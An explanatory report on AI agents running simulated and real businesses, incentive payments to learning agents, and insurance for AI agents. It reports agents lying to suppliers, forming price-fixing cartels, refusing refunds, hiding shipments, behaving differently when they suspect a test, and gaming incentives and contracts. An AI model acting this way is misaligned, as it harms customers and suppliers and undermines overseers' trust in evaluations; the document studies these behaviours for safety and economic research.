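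OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached $15,515, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. The three models Andon Labs tested next, in late September, all deceived suppliers, but none colluded. GPT-6 Sol kept goods suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7, from xAI, refused most refunds and wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds. When the three competed in the Arena, GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games.

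Magalhães (2026) reports in *IA caloteira* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon refused refunds and lied to customers while holding third place at the start of October, behind the two GPT-6 models. By mid-November another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had passed Astra with $16,484. Claude Fable 5.2, which suspected it was being tested throughout its simulated year, came twelfth with $9,628. Both figures come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report.

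The table ranks the models by their balance when running a machine alone. A dash means no finding either way.

| Model | Month | Balance ($) | Price-fixing | Lies to suppliers | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Nov | 16,484 | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept | 15,515 | – | None seen | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | Sept | 14,428 | No | Yes | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Oct | Third at the time | – | – | Refused |
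| Opus 5 | July | 11,182 | Yes, in all six games | Yes | Ignored complaints |
| Opus 4.7 | April | 10,937 | Yes | Yes | Denied |
| Grok 4.7 | Sept | 10,537 | No | Yes | Refused most |
| Fable 5.2 | Nov | 9,628 | – | – | – |
| Opus 5.5 | Sept | 9,235 | Rejected | Yes | Refused |
| Opus 4.6 | Feb | 8,018 | Yes | Yes | Promised but not paid |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 7,524 | Never accepted | None seen | – |
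| Opus 4.8 | May | Under 7,343 | Yes, less often | None seen | No false promises seen |
| Fable 5 | June | Under 7,343 | Yes, proposed it | Yes | – |

(Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were both outside the top ten in September, when tenth place stood at $7,343.)

### Profit without misconduct, and misconduct without profit

Misconduct does not predict a model's balance. Andon Labs found no lies by Astra, which earned about $4,300 more than Opus 5, a gap larger than the two models' combined margins of error. Fable 5 lied and colluded but earned less than either. Misconduct also changed within the Opus family, as Opus 5.5 stopped forming cartels but kept lying.

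Much of the difference comes from ordinary business skills that an agent can use honestly. The best models work steadily all year. They also buy their stock cheaply, which Andon Labs attributes to persistent bargaining or finding better suppliers.

Most of Opus 4.8's losses had causes other than its honesty, although the subtitle "Better Alignment, Worse Performance" could suggest otherwise. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it spent over $9,000 on a worthless "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced Coke well above its rivals and kept the price there after sales stopped. The drop in performance surprised the team so much that it first suspected a fault in the benchmark, according to a summary of a talk by Petersson from AI Engineer (2026).

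Opus 4.8 may also have reasoned too much. At the highest reasoning setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it filled its context more often and had to condense its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made it lose information. At a lower setting, it earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7.

Opus 4.8 may still have paid suppliers more because it was honest. Opus 4.7, which lied to suppliers, talked them down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. It is unknown how much of that difference came from the lies.

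In one run, an Opus 5.5 agent lied to a supplier and got a lower price. The agent was paying $1.35 per soda, and its current supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. The agent saved 35 cents a can, but the second supplier might have offered a low price without the lie.

Comparing different models cannot show how much misconduct earns, because the models also differ in skill. A better experiment would run the same model many times, with and without an instruction not to lie or collude, and compare the balances. The difference would estimate how much money the model gives up by following the instruction, and therefore how large a penalty or payment a designer would need to offset that loss.

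An owner who looks only at money has little reason to avoid a model that lies. Astra ended the year $1,087 ahead of GPT-6 Sol, but a year's run costs $810 in model fees with Astra and $104 with Sol. After fees, Astra's lead is only $381, well within the margin of error. The honest and dishonest agents are about equally good investments, and the owner cannot tell from the balance which is which.

### What the balances leave out

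Andon Labs reports examples and counts of misconduct but never totals the harm to customers, which can be very different from what the counts suggest. If a machine sells 50 drinks a day at $2 each, a cartel that raises the price by 34% costs customers $34 a day, assuming they all keep buying. Refusing 17 refunds would cost them the same amount. A reader of the transcripts might find the refusals worse, because each has a victim who complained.

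Some misconduct helps customers, who pay less when a cartel member cheats by cutting its price. TechFeed reports that Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut it. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Both acts were dishonest towards a rival, even though customers benefit from this kind of price cutting.

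Lies to suppliers mostly transfer money from supplier to buyer, such as the 35 cents per soda that Opus 5.5 gained from the second supplier's margin. The wider harm would come later if buyers' agents routinely invented quotes, because suppliers would stop believing real ones and honest buyers would lose a way to get a lower price. A simulation that starts afresh for each run cannot measure that harm.

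The number of runs is also small. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports five runs per model, and Andon Labs used six for the late September models. Opus 5.5 earned $1,947 less than Opus 5, but Opus 5's margin of error is $2,094, so their order is uncertain. Carbon's lead over Astra is also smaller than Astra's margin of error.

Counts of cartels have the same problem. Because there were only five Arena games, Andon Labs ran Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 through 12 more business simulations each. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 and Opus 4.8 in 4. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that wide would still appear about one time in ten. Part of the gap may also reflect that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to rivals. But coordination made up more than twice as large a share of Fable 5's emails as of Opus 4.8's.

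The simulated business also has narrower incentives than a real firm. A shop that cheats its customers risks losing them or facing a lawsuit, and its owner usually cares about both. In the simulation the owner asks only for money, and Andon Labs does not list reputation among the things that drive sales, so an agent that refuses a refund may lose nothing. The results are useful evidence of how agents behave when misconduct carries little penalty, but they don't show how the same agents would respond to fines, audits or an owner who asked for honest dealing.

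### Whether the results carry over to real businesses

The most serious doubt is that agents may behave differently when they recognise a simulation. Fable 5.2 recalled from the published paper that each product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a sensitivity to price. When a supplier closed, the model suspected a trap, and it took customers' complaints for test questions. It was partly right, because Andon Labs does build in failing suppliers and demands for refunds. It placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, so it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to this caution, because the model also bargained weakly and forgot things.

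An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can bias the results in either direction. It may behave better because it thinks an examiner is watching. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that, in a separate test built to tempt the model to cheat, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behavior. An agent may also behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation.

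Petersson responds, according to TechFeed, that a model's misconduct is not harmless just because the model knows it is in a simulation. Nobody has established that AI models can tell a benchmark from a real business as reliably as people who cheat in a video game can tell the game from real life. Andon Labs also expects models to manage entire businesses soon, so it wants to know how they behave over long periods with little supervision. Shorter tests can produce different results. Five days before the Opus 5 results came out, Anthropic reported that the model had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models.

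Petersson's argument shifts the burden of proof but does not show that the same agents would lie to real suppliers. Evidence from real businesses would be better, and Andon Labs has begun to collect it. The company uses AI agents to run a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) lists collusion and lying among the problems the company's deployments revealed.

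In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December, agents invent real businesses and compete on profit. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each. All 15 lost money over 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising and lost $203 per business. The profit ranking therefore put an agent that served no customers above the one that served nearly all of them.

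The agents' conduct differed too. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity". Three days of trading and a handful of incidents are too little evidence to rank the models by honesty, but the forms and customers were real, so at least minor dishonesty also occurs outside simulations.

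## Paying learning agents to choose what is best overall

An agent that earns more for its owner by harming others may stop if someone pays it enough. The economist Arthur Pigou wanted the state to tax harmful activities and subsidise helpful ones. In 1960 Ronald Coase argued that the parties can often reach the best outcome themselves by bargaining.

Suppose a factory sells its product for $10 a unit and spends q²/2 dollars to make q units. Each unit also pollutes a river, which costs a firm downstream $4. The factory's profit is highest at 10 units, where it earns $50 and the harm is $40. Profit minus harm is highest at 6 units, where the profit is $42 and the harm is $24. Cutting output from 10 to 6 costs the factory $8 and saves the downstream firm $16, so any payment between $8 and $16 from the firm to the factory leaves both better off.

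If the downstream firm has a right to clean water and charges $4 a unit for the pollution, the factory again makes 6 units. Output is the same whoever holds the right, which economists call invariance. But the factory keeps $18 if it has to pay for the pollution, and at least $50 if the downstream firm has to pay it to pollute less.

Economists call the general result the Coase theorem, although Coase did not state it exactly in his own paper, as *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) points out. The theorem assumes that bargaining costs little and that both sides know what each outcome is worth. According to *Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020), a simple proof also assumes that people maximise their own utility and behave the same whether or not they hold the right.

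Real bargains can fall short of this. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of Danish waterworks that could pay farmers to pollute less. The Coase theorem's prediction did not hold there, partly because the two sides had different information and acted strategically.

### Bargaining while both sides learn

Scheid and colleagues drop the assumption that the parties know their payoffs. In their model, two learning programs repeatedly choose from a fixed set of actions. The upstream program's earnings depend only on its own choice, while the downstream program's earnings depend on both choices.

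They measure success by welfare regret, which is the welfare that the best choices would have produced minus the welfare that the actual choices produced, added up over all rounds. In the earlier example with fast, slow and detour actions, the detour gives welfare of 1.5 and the fast action 1.0, so an agent that goes fast for 100 rounds adds 50 to welfare regret. Without payments, a capable upstream learner settles on the action that is best for itself, and welfare regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

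Scheid and colleagues prove that once the downstream program can offer payments, welfare regret is at most the sum of the two programs' own regrets. If each program learns to do well for itself, average welfare therefore approaches its maximum. The downstream program follows a procedure called BELGIC, which searches for the smallest payment that makes the upstream program choose each action, and then learns which action leaves the downstream program with the most after paying.

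The guarantee takes effect slowly. When both sides use a standard learning algorithm, welfare regret over T rounds grows roughly like T^(3/4), so cutting the average loss per round to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. In a simulation with ten output levels, the upstream firm preferred level 5, but level 8 was best for the two firms together. BELGIC moved the firm towards level 8 over 5 million rounds, which would take about 570 years at one round an hour. A full search with the theorem's batch lengths would have needed about 6.3 million rounds, so the simulation presumably used shorter batches or ended some searches early.

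### Helou's two-phase method

Helou extends this approach to problems in which today's choice affects tomorrow's options, such as pollution that builds up. The model is a Markov decision process, in which an action earns a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. At each step the principal posts a payment for every action, and the agent then chooses an action. The agent gets its own reward plus the payment, and the principal gets its own reward minus the payment. Welfare is the sum of the two rewards, because the payment cancels out.

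In the search phase, the principal looks for the smallest payment that would make the agent choose each action. With a single state, this is how much more the agent values its favourite action than that one. Fast, slow and detour are worth 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 to the agent, so the smallest payments are 0, 0.2 and 0.4.

The principal does not know these numbers, so it has to test offers. It keeps an offer fixed for a batch of rounds, observes what the agent mostly does, and halves the range in which the smallest payment could lie. For the detour, the search would begin like this:

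| Batch | Offer | Detour's worth with the offer | Agent mostly chooses | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.100 | Detour | 0 to 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.850 | Fast | 0.250 to 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.975 | Fast | 0.375 to 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.438 | 1.038 | Detour | 0.375 to 0.438 |
| 5 | 0.406 | 1.006 | Detour | 0.375 to 0.406 |

The batches have to become longer as the range narrows, because the agent has less reason to choose correctly. In the fifth batch, the detour is better by only about 0.006 a round. Suppose the agent's regret in a batch can be as high as the square root of the number of rounds. In 10,000 rounds, its regret can then reach 100. Going fast every time would give it a regret of only about 63, so the principal could learn nothing from its choices. In a million rounds, its regret can reach only 1,000, so it can go fast in at most 16% of the rounds. For this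 kind of learner, halving the error takes batches four times as long.

In the second phase, the principal treats the payment needed to get each action as a cost and uses a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to find the actions that leave it with the most after paying.

| Action | Worth to the agent | Smallest payment | Worth to the principal | Principal's net reward | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
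| Fast | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Slow | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Detour | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The principal chooses to pay for the detour, which is also the best action for welfare. This is no coincidence:

net reward = worth to the principal − smallest payment
= worth to the principal − (1.0 − worth to the agent)
= welfare − 1.0

The agent can get 1.0 from its favourite action, and this amount doesn't depend on which action the principal pays for. A principal that cares only about its own net reward therefore picks the action with the highest welfare.

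Helou's theorem states that the method's welfare regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, T, so average welfare approaches its maximum. The agent's own regret must grow no faster than T^κ, where κ is below 1, and the agent must visit every state about T^α times in each batch. The search aims for an error of T^(−β), and the batches are long enough for this if κ < α < 1 and β/α < 1 − κ. Apart from logarithmic factors, welfare regret then grows no faster than

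T^α + T^γ + T^κ

The first term is the welfare lost during the search. T^γ is the loss while the principal learns which actions to pay for, and T^κ is the loss from the agent's mistakes.

### Repairing the proof

The theorem is false as literally stated. Helou defines a rational agent by comparing its earnings with those of the policy that would be best without payments. An agent that always goes fast follows that policy, so it has no regret even if the principal offers 0.5 for the detour in every round. No payment would change its behaviour, and welfare would stay at 1.0.

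The definition is easy to fix. Scheid and colleagues compare the agent's action with the best action given the payment on offer, so an agent that ignores an offer of 0.5 has a regret of 0.1 per round. They also limit regret in each batch separately, so the agent cannot concentrate its mistakes in the batches that determine the payments. Helou's proof works as if the definition used the payment on offer.

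Even the repaired condition may be too strong for some real agents, such as the distribution agent in the pricing experiments.

With many states, a payment in one state can also change what the agent does before it gets there. Suppose an agent first chooses between a city route and a country route. In the city it can go fast for 1.0 or take the detour for 0.6, while the country route is worth 0.95 in total. Without any payments in the city, an offer of 0.05 is enough for the agent to choose the country route. The same offer is enough if the principal pays exactly 0.4 for the detour, because the agent then gets 1.0 in the city either way. If the principal pays 0.5 for the detour, the city is worth 1.1 and the smallest payment for the country route rises to 0.15.

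The single-state result therefore still holds if every payment is exactly the minimum. The agent then expects the same total reward as it would without payments, and the principal's total is welfare minus a constant. But Helou's principal has to pay slightly more because its estimates are imprecise. If each payment is 0.01 too high and one route offers ten more payments than another, the extra 0.10 can draw the agent to the wrong route. An agent may also return to the same state just to collect a payment again. Helou's proof leaves out these effects because it calculates the agent's future rewards as if there were no later payments.

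A principal can avoid the problem by working backwards from the last step and including later payments in the agent's future rewards. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) and *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) both calculate payments this way. A limited budget makes the payments harder to calculate. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) proves that finding the best way to spend a limited budget is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. The paper offers approximate methods for two classes of problem.

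The condition that the agent visits every state is also hard to meet, because the agent decides where to go. If it always goes fast, it may never reach the states that follow a detour, and the principal would have to pay it to go there before the search could begin.

### Agents that hold out for more

The search assumes that the agent accepts any offer that beats its alternatives, but a forward-looking agent may refuse a good offer now to get a better one later.

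Suppose the agent behaves as if it needed 0.7 to take the detour. The principal still pays for the detour, because it keeps 0.2 that way and would keep only 0.1 from the slow action. Welfare stays at 1.5, and the false price only moves 0.3 from the principal to the agent. But if the agent holds out for 0.85, the principal would keep only 0.05 from the detour, so it pays for the slow action instead. Welfare falls to 1.1, and the agent ends up with 1.0 instead of the 1.3 it would have received by asking for 0.7.

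A patient agent loses little by holding out. If the principal offers 0.5 per round for 1,000 rounds and the agent goes fast anyway, the agent gives up 100 in total. If holding out raises its later payment from 0.4 to 0.7 per round, it recovers the loss in about 330 rounds. The repaired regret condition excludes such an agent by assumption, but an agent trained to maximise long-run profit could learn to hold out.

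The agent can do even better by overstating the price of the slow action too. If it refuses to take the slow action for less than 0.3, the principal gains nothing from that action, and the agent can ask almost 0.9 for the detour. Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, prove a general version of this result for a principal that cannot verify costs and does not suspect manipulation. The agent still chooses the action with the highest surplus, so welfare does not suffer, but the agent keeps all of that surplus and the principal gains nothing from offering payments.

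Even if the principal can verify costs, the agent can hide its cheaper methods or waste effort to make the task look expensive. Wasted effort is a real loss, so welfare can fall. Deng and Li prove that welfare stays above 1/e of the maximum, or about 37%, when the agent chooses the manipulation that is best for itself. In some cases welfare is higher than it would be if the principal knew everything the agent could do.

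How much manipulation harms the principal depends on how far the agent is willing to depart from its best immediate choice. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies a principal that has to estimate one hidden number about the agent from noisy observations of the agent's actions. The agent's total squared departure over T rounds is at most C. The principal's regret grows like log T if C is very small, like C if it is larger, and like T once C reaches T. No learning rule can improve on these rates in the worst case, and a simple averaging rule achieves them even when C is unknown.

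A little manipulation can even help a principal whose learning rule is poor. In one of the paper's examples, the hidden number is 1 but the rule's estimate averages 0.462. The agent wants the estimate to be 3, and a small budget lets it push the average up to 0.476, which is closer to the truth. A larger budget leaves the principal worse off than no manipulation would, because the distorted actions hurt it more than the better estimate helps.

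The principal can defend itself by waiting before it uses what it learns. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) uses this delay against an agent that may misreport its private information and values later rewards less than immediate ones. If each round of delay reduces a reward's value by 5%, a reward 100 rounds away is worth 0.6% as much as one now, so the agent has little to gain by lying for it. Combined with other techniques, the delay keeps the principal's regret over T rounds to about the square root of T.

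Delay is much less effective when the agent's owner is patient. An owner who values next year's profit at 90% of this year's still values a gain six years away at 53% of the same gain today. A principal that deals with many agents could instead base each agent's payment on how the others behave, so that no agent gains from its own refusals. This would fail if the agents were copies of one model that all refused the same offers.

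A better-informed principal can also take advantage of the agent. In the model of Yılmaz and colleagues, the agent has mistaken beliefs about where its actions lead, and the principal knows the truth. In simulations on random problems, the principal promised this agent larger payments than it would promise an agent with correct beliefs, but it paid out less and did better overall, while the agent received less than it expected.

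The detour shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent believes that taking the detour earns a bonus half the time, but the true rate is 10%. A bonus of just over 0.8 then makes it take the detour, at an average cost to the principal of about 0.08. Welfare reaches its maximum of 1.5, but the agent's owner gets only 0.68, compared with 1.0 if nobody had offered a bonus.

### What the simulations test

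Helou's simulation, the source of the fast, slow and detour actions, tests a fixed subsidy for the detour, not the two-phase method. The Q-learning agent's own reward depends only on how quickly it reaches its goal, while accumulated pollution lowers the principal's reward at every step and again at the end. Without payments, the agent overwhelmingly chose the fast action. With the subsidy, it took more detours early in each episode, which reduced pollution and raised average welfare.

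Helou set the subsidy to offset what the agent lost by taking the detour, so the principal did not have to search for it, and the subsidy was the same in every state. The simulation therefore shows that a well-chosen payment can change what a simple learner does, but not that a principal can find such a payment while the agent is still learning, or that the method works on an agent that holds out for a larger payment.

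Ivanov and colleagues tested a method in which a principal learns what to pay an agent. The agent learns its best response to the current payments, and the principal then improves the payments given that response. If both steps are exact, a problem with T time steps needs at most T + 1 repetitions to reach an equilibrium in which each side acts optimally in every state.

In practice both steps are approximate, and a payment just below the threshold can change the agent's choice completely. The proposed remedy, called nudging, is to add small extra payments. In randomly generated problems with one agent, the principal came within 1–2% of the best possible result even without nudging.

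They then tested the method in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent collect coins on a seven-by-seven grid for 50 steps. Each agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. If the blue agent takes a red coin, it gains 0.2 and the red agent loses the chance to earn 1. Selfish agents therefore earn less in total than cooperative ones.

An outside principal recommended an action to each agent and learned payments that would make the recommendation worth following, whatever the other agent did. With these payments, the agents' combined reward matched that of fully cooperative agents, and the payments came to just over 30% of that reward. New agents trained from scratch under the learned payments achieved similar results and followed the recommendations in about 80–90% of states. Spending the same total on payments set at a fixed share of rewards worked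 much less well, because the payments were too large in some states and too small in others.

These results are more encouraging than Helou's, but they come from a favourable setting. During training, the principal had access to the agents' estimates of future rewards, which a competitor's agent would not reveal. The principal sought to maximise the agents' combined reward and treated payments as a minor cost, so the experiment does not show what a profit-seeking principal would do. On a smaller grid, the method needed a form of nudging to perform well.

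### Who pays

A profit-seeking principal maximises welfare in Helou's model because it receives the whole benefit of the agent's better choice. If it received only a third, the slow action would be worth 0.1 to it and the detour 0.3, less than the 0.2 and 0.4 it would have to pay for them. It would therefore offer nothing, and the agent would go fast. It would pay for the detour only if it received more than 44% of the benefit. Similarly, an insurer that saves money when its customers drive carefully may still pay them too little to do so, because some of the benefit goes to pedestrians and other insurers.

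The principal also has to see what the agent does. In an example from Ivanov and colleagues, a costly action raises the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 90% and costs the agent 0.8. The principal sees only the outcome and cannot fine the agent, so it has to offer 1 for the good outcome. It then pays 0.9 on average, 0.1 more than the action costs. The action raises welfare if the good outcome is worth more than 1 to the principal, but paying for it raises the principal's profit only if that value is above 1.125. Between those values, a profit-seeking principal won't pay for the action, and welfare stays below its maximum.

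Payments can also benefit those who make and receive them at other people's expense. In the two-shop example, each shop earned $1 a day at the competitive price of $1.02. One shop could pay the other to join it in charging $2, which would raise their combined profit from $2 to $100 a day. The extra $98 would come from customers, but Helou's measure of welfare includes only the principal and the agent, so the deal would count as a success.

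Bargaining is harder when a choice harms many parties. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes this problem among firms that replace workers with AI. Displaced workers spend less, so each firm's layoffs reduce demand for every other firm's products. A bargain to fix this would need all the firms to join and stay in, and Coase acknowledged that private bargaining breaks down with so many parties.

Small groups of agents may be able to pay each other. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, study promises by one player to pay another if the other sticks to an agreed action. In the earlier example, two agents each get 1.5 if both take the detour, but either could get 1.9 by going fast, which would cut the other's reward to 0.6. If each puts slightly more than 0.4 into an account that pays the other only for taking the detour, an agent that goes fast gains 0.4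 but loses a slightly larger payment. Each has good reason to make the promise, because it would lose 0.9 if the other went fast. When both keep to the agreement, the payments cancel out and each still gets 1.5.

This arrangement needs a reliable way to check what each agent did. In some games, a player could also gain by changing its promises and its action together. A mediator that makes both binding prevents this. The players can then reach the best outcome for the group in any finite game without outside money.

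A government or platform could pay instead. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) proves that if the desired outcome is already a Nash equilibrium, payments can guide low-regret learners to it while the average payment shrinks towards zero. But both agents taking the detour is not an equilibrium without payments, so an outside payer would have to give each agent at least 0.4 in every round, indefinitely. A tax of slightly more than 0.4 on going fast and 0.2 on going slow would also make both take the detour. The government would pay nothing, but it would need the power to tax both agents' owners.

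## Insurance contracts that charge firms for their agents' risks

An insurance premium can work like a tax on risky behaviour, with an insurer instead of a government setting the rate. A firm that runs an AI agent buys cover for the harm the agent does, and the insurer charges more if the agent is more dangerous. This makes the insurer a principal, because the premium, deductible and exclusions affect how much the firm gains by making its agent safer.

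Suppose a bookkeeping firm's agent has a 2% chance each year of making an error that costs clients $1 million. Paying someone to approve the agent's work would cost $8,000 a year and halve the risk. Expected harm would fall from $20,000 to $10,000 a year, so approval would raise welfare by $2,000 a year. But the firm has only $300,000 and would go bankrupt before paying more. The table shows the firm's expected yearly cost.

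| Arrangement | Without approval | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $6,000 | $11,000 |
| Full cover, same premium either way | $20,000 | $28,000 |
| Full cover, premium equal to expected harm | $20,000 | $18,000 |

Only the last arrangement makes approval worthwhile. Full cover at a fixed premium creates moral hazard by removing even the weak incentive the uninsured firm had. Deductibles and exclusions leave some losses with the firm, but it can't lose more than it owns. Even a $300,000 deductible would make approval worth only $3,000 to this firm.

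The table also shows why the firm might not buy insurance. Going without cover costs it $6,000, because its clients bear most of the risk. It will pay $18,000 only if clients or the law require it to have cover.

### What cover firms can buy

Most cover for AI agents is unintended. Older policies against cyberattacks or professional errors often neither explicitly cover AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that it made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. Insurers have not priced this risk, so a firm with a safer agent saves nothing on its premium. It is also uncertain whether such policies would pay claims. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that companies are still working out whether an autonomous AI system counts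 as a cyber attacker, and who is liable for what it does.

Some insurers are removing "silent cover" for AI, which exists when a policy neither mentions nor excludes a risk. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, introduced an exclusion for injury and damage arising from generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick.

Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a policy that the American insurer Cowbell launched in November for small and medium-sized businesses. It covers failures such as an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or producing inaccurate output. In one of Cowbell's examples, an agent misreads approval statuses and pays for cancelled orders. Cowbell assesses how well a firm monitors its AI tools, how much authority they have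 and what controls the firm has set, and it wants to use continuous data to do so.

The reinsurer Munich Re bases premiums on a model's quality and the stability of its performance (Munich Re, *Frequently Asked Questions*). With Mosaic, a specialist insurer, it offers developers and vendors up to 15 million euros or dollars of cover against defined performance failures (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines a safety standard, audits and insurance. Its auditors try to make an agent leak data or act dangerously, and the price of insurance reflects how safe the system is (Fortune, 2025).

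The discount must also be large enough to change the firm's choice. If approval lowered the bookkeeping firm's premium by less than $8,000, the firm would still do without approval.

### How a firm can game the contract

An insurer that charges for risk also gives firms a reason to make their agents look safer than they are. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) analyses five ways to do this under a contract that charges for each risky action. Before the agent acts, software calculates the charge by comparing the proposed action with an agreed safe alternative. If the charge exceeds the firm's budget, the software substitutes the safe alternative or asks a person to decide.

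A firm could lower its charges by choosing the safe alternative after seeing the price, so the contract fixes that alternative in advance. A firm could also lower its charges by splitting a large action into small ones, so the contract charges for the running total. Suppose the first $100 of refunds is free and the charge is 50% of anything above that. The charge for a single $1,000 refund is $450, but ten $100 refunds would be free if the contract priced each separately.

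The firm can get around this by opening ten accounts and refunding $100 from each. Chen proposes adding up the refunds from all accounts under common control. In the paper's example, the combined total has no free allowance, so the charge is $500. Applying the original formula to the combined total would also close the loophole, with a charge of $450. Either way, the insurer has to know which accounts belong to the same firm.

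Unreliable output is a less obvious way to avoid charges. If an agent garbles its instructions, the software cannot read them, so nothing happens and the contract has nothing to price. Suppose a successful action is worth 2 to the firm, a failure costs it 1 and the average charge is 5. Succeeding leaves the firm with 2 − 5 = −3 and failing leaves it with −1, so failing pays 2 more. A fee of 2 per failure removes the gain. In general:

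smallest fee = average charge − value of a success − cost of a failure

The insurer may not know the last two amounts. A fee equal to the average charge, 5 in this example, is enough in all normal cases, but it punishes honest failures more than necessary.

With these numbers, the firm would do better not to run the agent. The loophole matters more if the firm is paid to sign up. One version of Chen's contract gives firms an advance payment equal to the amount by which expected charges exceed the insurer's costs. If that payment is 3.5 per action, the firm earns 0.5 when an action succeeds and 2.5 when it fails.

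A fee based on the average charge can also be too low if the firm chooses which actions fail. Suppose half the actions carry a charge of 1 and half a charge of 9. The firm gains 9 − 2 − 1 = 6 when an expensive action fails, which is more than a fee of 2 or even the average charge of 5. Chen's contract partly addresses this by pricing an ambiguous action at its most expensive interpretation.

Chen also applied the formula to data from language models. Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, produced unreadable actions in all six pilot runs, though its failure rate in a larger set of runs was about 36%. Three other models had no such failures. The average charge was about $7,131, roughly five times the typical loss from a harmful action. If a success is worth $1,350 and a failure costs $500, the firm loses about $5,782 per action with a reliable model and $500 with one that always fails.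 The firm gains from failure because the charge is so high, and it would gain nothing if the insurer charged $1,350, about the typical loss.

Finally, a firm can name one model in the contract and run another. Suppose the charge is 50% of refunds for a reliable model and 70% for a less reliable one. On $1,000 of refunds, a firm running the less reliable model saves $200 by naming the reliable one. If the insurer catches 30% of such firms, the penalty has to be at least $200/0.3, or about $667, to offset that saving. If it catches 5%, the penalty has to be at least $4,000, and if it catches none, no penalty can deter them. Chen assumes that the insurer never accuses an honest firm. If it wrongly accused 5% of them, a $667 penalty would cost honest firms an average of about $33.

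Chen proves that the clauses together leave a firm nothing to gain from any of the five tactics, provided that it keeps the same model throughout and the insurer has some chance of detecting each profitable lie. The firm could still use a sixth tactic, influencing the data the insurer uses to set charges. The proof also covers only the firm's conduct, and Chen warns that "strategy-proofness is not safety". A customer could still trick an agent that the firm has declared honestly into paying a false refund.

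### Pricing an agent by its actions

The contract needs a charge that reflects how much harm an action is likely to do. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, calculate one from the record of an agent's actions on each job. Their rules score every action on how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it happens and how clearly any loss could be traced to it. The irreversibility score multiplies the others, so reading a file adds no risk. Because the same action can be harmless in a test system and ruinous at a bank, the rules then combine the action's score with the customer's assets and the policy terms to estimate the insured loss.

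Xu and colleagues first tried this on 25,000 simulated jobs. A single price for everyone using the same product was off by $17,700 on average, while a price based on the action records was off by $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. Low-risk customers then left, and the price rose, as in the earlier example of adverse selection.

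The $569 figure is weak evidence of how accurate the method would be in practice, because the simulated losses came from the same kind of rules the method uses. Insurers do not yet have a history of settled claims involving AI agents against which to test it. Expert reviewers accepted 295 of the 300 estimates they reviewed without changes, which supports the rules' logic but not the dollar amounts.

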